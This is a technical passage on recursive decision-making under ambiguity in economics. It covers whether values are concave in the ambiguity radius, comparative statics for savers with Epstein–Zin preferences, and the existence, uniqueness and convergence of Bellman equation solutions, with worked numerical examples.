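Tzortzis and colleagues extend the concavity claim to problems with many stages and one common radius. That claim is false, and the two-move gamble suggests why. If rewards were convex in the radius, its middle maxmin score in the table above could not exceed 3.66, the average of the other two, but it is 3.68. With a radius of $r_0$ for the first move and $r_1$ for the second, the score is

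$$4.5 - 3r_0 - 5r_1 - 2r_0r_1,$$

which is linear in each radius separately. The last term appears because ambiguity about the second move widens the gap between the two branches, so ambiguity about the first move does more harm.

In the gamble, nature can change only the chance of an up move, whereas Tzortzis and colleagues let it move probability to any state. The claim fails there as well. Suppose a process goes to state A or state B with equal probability. The final cost is 4 from A, and either 0 or 10 with equal probability from B. If nature can move $m$ of probability at every step, for $m$ up to 1/2, the worst cost is $4 + 6m$ from A and $5 + 10m$ from B. At the start it is $4.5 + 9m + 4m^2$, which curves upwards in $m$.

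The proof averages two worst-case distributions over whole paths and wrongly assumes that the result respects the average radius at every stage. In the gamble, an equal-weight average of the worst cases for radius 0 and radius 0.2 violates this assumption. After a down move, the path is more likely to have come from the radius-0.2 distribution, so the probability of an up move is 0.617, but a radius of 0.1 allows at most 0.6.

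Even a single radius at a later stage can break the pattern. Suppose the first move is up with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An up move leads to a sure 2.5, and a down move leads to the gamble between 0 and 6, which is worth $3 - 6r$. While the gamble is the better branch, its worst-case weight is 0.4, and the score falls by 2.4 per unit of $r$. Once $r$ passes 1/12, the gamble is the worse branch, its weight rises to 0.6, and the score falls by 3.6 per unit. The result is therefore safe to state for the value at a point as a function of the radius at that point.

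### When a better state has a higher value

The state can serve as the parameter. Light's lecture notes give three conditions under which the value rises with the state when the objective is expected payoff. The immediate payoff must rise with the state, a higher state must allow every action that a lower one does, and a higher state must lead to a better distribution of next states, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if every increasing function has at least as high an average under it. For a single number such as wealth, this means that the chance of exceeding any level is at least as high.

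The same proof works for other one-step rules if $M$ rises with the state for every increasing list of future values. Under maxmin, this holds if each distribution admitted in the higher state dominates some distribution admitted in the lower one, because the worst case in the higher state is then at least as good as the worst case in the lower one.

The condition on actions can easily fail in practice. For example, if only households with wealth of up to 10 can claim a benefit of 3, a household with 10 ends up with 13, while a household with 11 stays at 11.

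Flynn and colleagues show that riskier returns lower the value at all earlier dates if the value is also concave in wealth. Without concavity, more risk can raise the value. The job seeker in the first section could turn down bad offers, so the value $\max\{c, w\}$ is convex in the wage. If the offers spread from 10, 20 and 30 to 0, 20 and 40, their average stays the same, but the value of waiting in the middle period rises from 30.6 to 33.6.

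### A lower value does not tell us what people do

When ambiguity about investments grows, the future is worth less to a saver. The saver has a reason to consume more today, because saving is less rewarding, but also a reason to consume less, because they are poorer. Flynn and colleagues work out which effect is stronger.

In the simplest case, each unit of savings yields a certainty equivalent of $g$ units of future utility, whatever the person's wealth $w$. Consuming $c$ leaves a future utility of $v = g(w-c)$, and at the optimum the marginal rate of substitution between consumption and future utility is $g$. If $g$ falls by 1%, $c/v$ rises by $\psi$%, where $\psi$ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Since $c/(w-c)$ equals $g$ times $c/v$, it changes by $\psi - 1$ per cent. Bad news about investments, which lowers $g$, therefore raises consumption if $\psi > 1$, lowers it if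 $\psi < 1$, and does not change it if $\psi = 1$.

For example, an Epstein–Zin saver with $\beta = 1/2$ has 100 to spend over two periods, and savings either double or halve. The saver is neutral towards risk but evaluates ambiguity by maxmin. If the probability of doubling is known to be 1/2, $g$ is 1.25. If it can lie anywhere within a radius of 0.1 around 1/2, $g$ falls to 1.1.

| Elasticity $\psi$ | Consumption today, radius 0 | Consumption today, radius 0.1 | Value, radius 0 | Value, radius 0.1 |
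|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 52.8 | 51.2 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55.9 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 47.6 | 56.3 | 52.5 |

The value falls in every row, but consumption rises in some rows and falls in others. The same comparison applies to greater risk aversion, worse returns or a smaller choice of investments, since each lowers $g$.

In general, a shock can change the total value of savings and the value of an extra unit of savings by different percentages. Flynn and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the percentage change in the value of an extra unit divided by the percentage change in the total value. They prove that if the value of the future is concave in savings, a shock that makes the future more valuable raises consumption when $\varepsilon\psi < 1$ and lowers it when $\varepsilon\psi > 1$. Someone who saves 50 and will receive later income with a present value of 50 has $\varepsilon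 = 2$ for a change in the interest rate, so the dividing line is an elasticity of 1/2. We can't tell from the evidence which side people are on, because estimates of the elasticity vary widely around the 0.5 mentioned earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.4 across 33 articles from leading economics journals in a survey that Flynn and colleagues cite.

Predicting whether the best action rises or falls with a parameter requires knowing how the differences in value between actions change, not just the values themselves. A function has increasing differences if the gain from a higher action grows with the parameter. The highest and lowest of the best actions then both rise with the parameter, a result that goes back to the mathematician Donald Topkis.

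Light uses this to show when a more patient decision maker takes higher actions. The value must rise with the state, and higher actions must lead to better states, so that a higher action never lowers the future part of the score. A higher $\beta$ then magnifies any future gain. The payoffs and transitions must also be supermodular, which for numbers means they have increasing differences, so a higher state never reduces the gain from a higher action. The sets of feasible actions must fit the same pattern. These conditions concern expected payoffs, and increasing differences can fail under maxmin because the worst prior may change between actions. For instance, $x + e$ and 1 both have increasing differences, but their minimum doesn't. When $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the minimum rises by 1 if $e = 0$ and doesn't change if $e = 1$.

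Even if a parameter raises the best action in every state, it may not raise later actions, because it also changes which states occur. A more patient shop might order more today, start tomorrow with more stock and then order less. *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (Light, 2020) shows that expected actions rise at every date if the best action rises with both the state and the parameter, and if higher states and actions make higher next states more likely.

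Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, asks when a change in payoffs moves everybody towards the safer of two actions, whatever their beliefs and risk aversion. The riskier action must not improve in any state where it is the worse of the two, the safer action must not get worse in any state where the riskier one is better, and the sizes of the changes must meet a further condition. A bonus of 1 for both actions in every state fails the first requirement, and withdrawing the bonus fails the second. The bonus raises everybody's value, but it can push some people towards the riskier action and others towards the safer one.

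Ambiguity can also change the value without changing any decisions. In the total variation recursion, the extra term is half the radius $R$ times the difference between the highest and lowest future costs. If every action in every state gives the next state with the lowest future cost a probability of at least $R/2$, this term is the same for all actions and states, so the controller acts as if the model were exact.

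### Extra options without commitment

A new option cannot lower a recursive value, because the maximum is over a larger set. It cannot lower the commitment value either, since the old strategies are still available. But it can lower the score of a consistent planner.

In the bent coin example, the decision maker planned to keep the gamble but took a sure 3 instead after a down move. A consistent planner foresees this, so being offered the 3 lowers their score at the start from 4.4 to 4.04.

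Raising a payoff can have the same effect. Suppose the offer is a sure $x$ instead of a sure 3. While $x$ is below 2.4, the planner ignores it after a down move and the score is 4.4. As $x$ passes 2.4, the score drops to 3.68, then climbs back to 4.4 as $x$ reaches 3.6. The general proof fails at the maximum because it requires that whatever looks better after a down move also looks better from the start. When $x$ is between 2.4 and 3.6, the sure $x$ looks better after a down move, but the gamble looks better from the start. Free information can lower this planner's score for the same reason.

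Flynn and colleagues point out that their result about saving does not require the saver to control later decisions. Applying it still requires knowing whether the future has become more or less valuable, and when the saver cannot commit, having more future options is no longer enough to determine that.

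## Do the values converge as the horizon grows?

The horizon is also a parameter, but it can grow without limit. A model without a last period has no terminal payoffs to start from, and its value function has to solve a Bellman equation with the same unknown function on both sides. Suppose that payoffs and one-step rules don't depend on the date, and write

$$(Bv)(x) = \max_{a \in A(x)} W\big(x, a, M_{x,a}(v)\big).$$

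If the terminal payoffs are $g$, the value with $n$ periods to go is $B^n g$, the result of $n$ applications of $B$ to $g$. An infinite-horizon value is a function $v$ that satisfies $v = Bv$. As $n$ grows, $B^n g$ may not converge, and if it does, the limit may depend on $g$. The equation $v = Bv$ may also have other solutions.

### When every step shrinks differences

Maxmin, variational and multiplier certainty equivalents never change by more than the largest change in their inputs, and neither does a maximum over a fixed set of actions. With the additive aggregator and bounded payoffs, therefore,

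$$\|Bv - Bw\| \le \beta\,\|v - w\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest difference in any state. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction if $\beta < 1$.

The values with $n$ and $n+1$ periods to go then differ by at most $\beta^n\|Bg - g\|$. These differences add up to a finite total, so the values converge to some $v^*$, which solves the equation. A second solution at distance $d$ from the first would need $d \le \beta d$, so $d$ is zero. Applying the inequality $n$ times also gives the rate:

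$$\|B^n g - v^*\| \le \beta^n\,\|g - v^*\|.$$

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.96, then $v^*$ lies between 0 and 25. Starting from zero, the iteration comes within 0.01 of $v^*$ in at most 192 periods, and the error bound halves about every 17 periods.

Suppose that a person receives 1 after each up move and nothing after each down move, and that the probability of an up move can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 on each move. Under maxmin, the value before the next move is $c_n = 0.4 + 0.96\,c_{n-1}$, which converges to 10 whatever the terminal payoff. With 50 moves to go, the value is 8.70 if the terminal payoff is 0 and 11.30 if it is 20. The multiplier rule with a reference probability of 1/2 and a penalty of 1 replaces the 0.4 with 0.380, and the limit is 9.50. Without discounting, each move would add 0.4 forever, and the equation $c = 0.4 + c$ has no solution.

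Sargent and Stachurski prove the contraction property under weaker conditions. Adding a positive constant to all future values must raise the certainty equivalent by at most that constant, and any increase in the certainty equivalent must raise the aggregator by at most $\beta$ times as much. These conditions cover the Leontief aggregator and even a decision maker who evaluates tomorrow by the median of its possible values. If the discount factor varies between states, $B$ may contract over several steps even when it does not contract in one. For example, if the factor alternates between 1.02 and 0.9, differences shrink by 8.2% every two periods.

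Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, study households that save against uncertain income and use the multiplier rule. They prove that a unique value function exists for every positive penalty, whether utility from consumption is bounded or unbounded.

### Why Epstein–Zin needs a different argument

Consider a person with Epstein–Zin utility, an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.25, a $\beta$ of 1/2 and a constant consumption of 1. One step back turns a future value $V$ into

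$$F(V) = \big(0.5 + 0.5\,V^{0.2}\big)^5,$$

a function that Sargent and Stachurski use to show why the contraction argument fails. Raising $V$ from 0 to 0.0001 raises $F$ from 0.031 to 0.065, about 340 times as much. Nevertheless, the values converge quickly from zero: 0.031, 0.237, 0.513, 0.724, and 0.995 after ten steps. If we measure utility by $u = V^{0.2}$ instead, the step becomes $0.5 + 0.5u$, which halves every error.

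With the additive aggregator, smooth ambiguity has the same problem if $\phi$ is a square root, because the square root magnifies errors near zero. The problem does not arise if $\phi$ is exponential, because the rule is then translation invariant.

Under uncertainty, a change of units usually can't make the whole recursion linear, but it can make it convex or concave. Ren and Stachurski show that this is enough. Let $H(x,a,v)$ be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation before the maximum. They require that:

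- $H$ never falls when future values rise;
- $H$ is convex in the future values;
- there are bounded continuous functions $w_1 \le w_2$ and a number $\varepsilon > 0$ with $H(x,a,w_1) \ge w_1(x)$ and $H(x,a,w_2) \le w_2(x) - \varepsilon$ for every state and action;
- $H$ is continuous, and the sets of actions are closed, bounded and vary continuously with the state.

The equation then has exactly one continuous solution between $w_1$ and $w_2$. The finite-horizon values converge to this solution at a geometric rate from any continuous starting function in this range. A policy is optimal exactly when it picks a maximising action in every state.

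A single state shows why this works. Here $B$ is an increasing convex function of one number. The difference $B(v) - v$ is also convex, and it is at least zero at $w_1$ and negative at $w_2$. A convex function that was zero at two points could not be negative to the right of both, so $B(v) = v$ at only one point $v^*$. Above $v^*$, each step multiplies the error by at most

$$\frac{B(w_2) - v^*}{w_2 - v^*} < 1,$$

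the slope of the line between the two points on the graph. Below $v^*$ the graph is no steeper.

Convexity matters because a maximum of convex functions is convex, but a maximum of concave functions need not be concave. For minimisation problems the conditions are reversed, so $H$ is concave and the strict inequality holds at $w_1$.

### Changing the units of Epstein–Zin utility

In the Epstein–Zin Bellman equation, let $\hat V = V^\alpha$ and $\kappa = \alpha/\rho$. If $\alpha$ is negative, a higher $V$ means a lower $\hat V$, so the maximum becomes a minimum:

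$$\hat V(x) = \min_a \Big\{(1-\beta)\,c(x,a)^\rho + \beta\big(\mathbb{E}\,\hat V\big)^{1/\kappa}\Big\}^{\kappa}.$$

The expectation is now linear in $\hat V$. The remaining function, $t \mapsto (b + \beta t^{1/\kappa})^\kappa$, is concave when $\kappa$ is negative or at least 1, and a minimum of concave functions is concave. If $0 < \alpha < \rho$, the problem remains a maximisation, and the function is convex because $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. Ren and Stachurski's method therefore covers every case in which the person prefers early news. Their bracketing functions are, in effect, the utility of consuming the lowest possible amount for ever and the utility of consuming slightly more than the highest possible amount for ever.

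Suppose consumption is 5 or 20 with equal chances in every period, with $\beta = 0.9$, $\alpha = -1$ and $\rho = 1/2$. The value before the next draw depends on the terminal value as follows:

| Terminal value | 10 periods | 50 periods | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 10.83 | 10.87 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 10.92 | 10.87 |

The same approach works for smooth ambiguity when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is at least 1, relative risk aversion is above 1, and the coefficient of ambiguity aversion $\eta$ is higher than relative risk aversion. The new unit is $V^{1-\eta}$. In this unit, the average across models is an ordinary average, and the average within each model is a power mean with an exponent between 0 and 1, which is concave.

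### Mixing the two kinds of recursion

*On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* combines the Epstein–Zin aggregator, which has a constant elasticity of substitution, with the multiplier certainty equivalent. Both are concave in future values, but the Bellman equation takes a maximum, so neither version of the previous argument applies.

The paper uses another property, strong subhomogeneity. If every future value falls by 10%, today's value falls by less than 10%, because today's payoff has not changed. Formally, there is a continuous increasing function $\psi$ with $s < \psi(s) < 1$ and

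$$B(sv) \ge \psi(s)\,Bv \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Suppose all values lie between $\varepsilon > 0$ and $K$. A solution $v^*$ exists because the iterates of $B$ starting from the constant $\varepsilon$ rise at every step and never exceed $K$. Let $s_0 = \varepsilon/K$. Any starting function $g$ lies between $s_0v^*$ and $v^*/s_0$, and $Bg$ lies between $s_1v^*$ and $v^*/s_1$, where $s_1 = \psi(s_0)$ is closer to 1. Repeating this step with $s_{n+1} = \psi(s_n)$ gives numbers that increase to a limit satisfying $s = \psi(s)$, so the limit is 1. Therefore $B^n g$ converges to $v^*$, and $v^*$ is the only solution.

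The proof also gives a bound on the error, $K(1/s_n - 1)$. For $0 < \rho < 1$ the function $\psi$ is

$$\psi(s)^\rho = 1 - \lambda\,(1 - s^\rho), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\beta K^\rho}{(1-\beta)\varepsilon^\rho + \beta K^\rho}.$$

The method also works for Epstein–Zin certainty equivalents, whether or not the person prefers early news. In the example with consumption of 5 or 20, $\lambda$ is 0.947, and the formula guarantees an error of at most 1.4 after 50 periods. The actual error is below 0.05.

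Payoffs must be bounded above and away from zero. When $\rho$ is positive, payoffs need not be bounded away from zero if the value after two steps of backward induction from zero is bounded away from zero in every state. This holds, for example, when a saver who may have nothing left today receives a new random income tomorrow.

### A deterministic example with two limits

Let consumption be 1 in every period, with no uncertainty, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\rho = -1$, an elasticity of 1/2. If the terminal value is $g$, the value with $n$ periods to go satisfies

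$$\frac{1}{V} = 1 + 0.9^n\left(\frac1g - 1\right).$$

| Terminal value $g$ | 10 periods | 50 periods | 100 periods | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 0.974 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 1 |

As the horizon grows, the values converge to 1 from any positive terminal value, though a tiny one takes a long time. With a terminal value of zero, they converge to 0, which also solves the equation. The person in this example dislikes uneven consumption so much that a worthless future makes the whole plan worthless, however distant that future is.

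Setting $V_T = 0$ to represent nothing happening after the last period therefore gives the wrong answer. Leaving the future out means dropping the term $\beta/V_{t+1}$, which corresponds to an infinite terminal value. The value with $n$ periods of consumption is then $1/(1 - 0.9^n)$, which falls from 10 towards 1. With $\rho = 1/2$, dropping the future is the same as setting it to zero, and the value $(1 - 0.9^n)^2$ rises from 0.01 towards 1. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* proves in general that values computed without the future term in the last period rise with the horizon when $\rho$ is positive and fall when it is negative.

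Terminal values that change with the horizon can produce still more limits. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* points out that, in this constant-consumption example,

$$V_t = \big(1 + A\beta^{-t}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

solves the recursion for every $A \ge 0$. With $\rho = 1/2$ and $A = 1$, utility is 4 today, 4.46 next period, 15 after ten periods and 38,000 after fifty, while consumption is always 1. Each number is correct given the next one, but only the expectation of even higher utility later supports it. A model that ends at date $T$ with the terminal value $(1 + 0.9^{-T})^2$ gives a value of 4 at the start for every $T$.

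The ordinary discounted sum has such solutions too. In the maxmin example, $10 + A\beta^{-t}$ satisfies the recursion for every $A$, and the contraction argument rules out nonzero $A$ only because it is restricted to bounded functions. When consumption grows without bound, the natural restriction is to keep utility within fixed multiples of consumption. In the constant-consumption example, only $V_t = 1$ satisfies this restriction.

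### How fast consumption can grow

Suppose consumption grows by the factor $h$ every period, and look for a utility of the form $V_t = f\,C_t$, where $C_t$ is consumption. Working back one period gives

$$f_n^\rho = (1-\beta) + \beta h^\rho f_{n-1}^\rho.$$

The terms converge if $\beta h^\rho < 1$. Otherwise $f_n^\rho$ grows without limit, so utility becomes infinite when $\rho$ is positive and shrinks to zero when $\rho$ is negative. Convergence therefore requires that consumption not grow too fast when the elasticity is above 1, or too slowly when it is below 1.

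Under uncertainty, the paper on unbounded consumption replaces $h$ with the certainty equivalent of next period's consumption divided by today's, which can vary with the state. For positive $\rho$, a utility exists if $h$ stays below $\beta^{-1/\rho}$ by a fixed margin in every state, and none exists if $h$ is at least $\beta^{-1/\rho}$ in every state. For negative $\rho$, a utility exists if $h$ stays above $\beta^{-1/\rho}$ by a fixed margin in every state, and no positive utility exists if $h$ never exceeds it. The utility is unique among those within fixed multiples of consumption if the certainty equivalent is concave and, for positive $\rho$, $h$ also stays away from zero. The existence result requires the certainty equivalent to be monotone and continuous, and to fall by no more than a given percentage when all future values fall by that percentage. The non-existence result requires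 it to scale exactly with future values.

The paper applies these tests to a model by Nengjiu Ju and Jianjun Miao. The economy is in either a high-growth regime, where growth averages 2.3%, or a low-growth regime, where it averages −6.8%. People observe consumption but not the regime. With $\beta = 0.975$ and an elasticity of 1.5, the threshold for $h$ is 1.079.

| Certainty equivalent | Elasticity | Range of $h$ | Requirement |
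|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ambiguity | 1.5 | 0.968 to 1.019 | below 1.079, above 0 |
| Robust control (multiplier) | 1 | 0.968 to 1.019 | bounded, above 0 |
| Multiple priors (maxmin) | 1.5 | 0.934 | below 1.079, above 0 |

Each model has exactly one utility that stays between fixed multiples of consumption. The uniqueness result for smooth ambiguity was new. Under multiple priors, the person always plans for the low-growth regime, so $h$ doesn't depend on their current beliefs.

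Ambiguity aversion makes it harder for growth to push utility to infinity. Under multiple priors, growth factors in both regimes would have to be 15.5% higher before utility failed to exist. Under smooth ambiguity, an increase of 8.3% is enough for utility not to exist if the probability of staying in the low-growth regime also falls from 0.516 to 0.2.

These tests are inconclusive when $h$ is above the threshold in some states and below it in others. A theorem in Sargent and Stachurski settles this case for Epstein–Zin utility with finitely many states that can all be reached from one another. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entry for moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is the transition probability times $\ell_j^\alpha$, where $\ell_j$ is the growth factor in state $j$. Then $\Lambda^{1/\alpha}$ replaces $h$, and a utility exists exactly when $\beta\Lambda^{\rho/\alpha}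 < 1$.

In a standard two-state model, for example, consumption grows by 5.4% or falls by 1.6%, and the chance of remaining in either state is 0.43. With $\beta$ at 0.95 and both relative risk aversion and the elasticity at 10, the tests on $h$ show that a utility exists if both growth factors rise by less than 4.0%, and that none exists if they rise by 5.0% or more. The exact cut-off is 4.4%.

### Several solutions at unit elasticity

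When the elasticity is 1, the aggregator is $c^{1-\beta}m^\beta$. If the certainty equivalent scales with future values and $U_t$ is a solution, then so is $b^{\beta^{-t}}U_t$ for every $b$ between 0 and 1. With constant consumption of 1, $b = 1/2$ and $\beta = 0.9$, utility is 0.5 today, 0.46 next period and 0.14 after ten periods. These extra solutions depend on the date, so requiring the ratio of utility to consumption to depend only on the current state could exclude them.

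That restriction is not always enough. In a model of rare disasters, the state is the disaster intensity $H$, the expected number of disasters in the next month. With monthly data and an elasticity of 1.9, only one utility within fixed multiples of consumption has the form of consumption times a function of $H$. (Since $h$ falls to zero as $H$ grows, the theorem does not rule out other kinds of solution.) With an elasticity of 1, there are two:

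$$U_t \approx C_t\,e^{0.37 - 83.4H_t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_t \approx C_t\,e^{-3.02 - 278.1H_t}.$$

At the average intensity of about one disaster every 42 years, the first is 1.23 times consumption and the second is 0.028 times consumption.

The terminal value determines which one appears. Suppose the terminal value is consumption times $e^{-aH}$. One month earlier, the value has the same form, apart from a constant factor, with $a$ replaced by

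$$0.9992\left(0.501 + \frac{0.993\,a}{1 - 0.0000216\,a}\right).$$

If $a$ starts anywhere from 0 up to but not including 278.1, repeating this step brings it to 83.4. A terminal value equal to consumption ($a = 0$) therefore leads to the first utility. If $a$ starts at exactly 278.1, it doesn't change, which gives the second utility. If it starts above 278.1, it grows until the value drops to zero.

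In Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's model of long-run risk, expected consumption growth varies slowly over time. This model also has two utilities of this kind if volatility is constant and the elasticity is 1. When expected growth is at its average, the two utilities are 1.12 and 0.30 times consumption.
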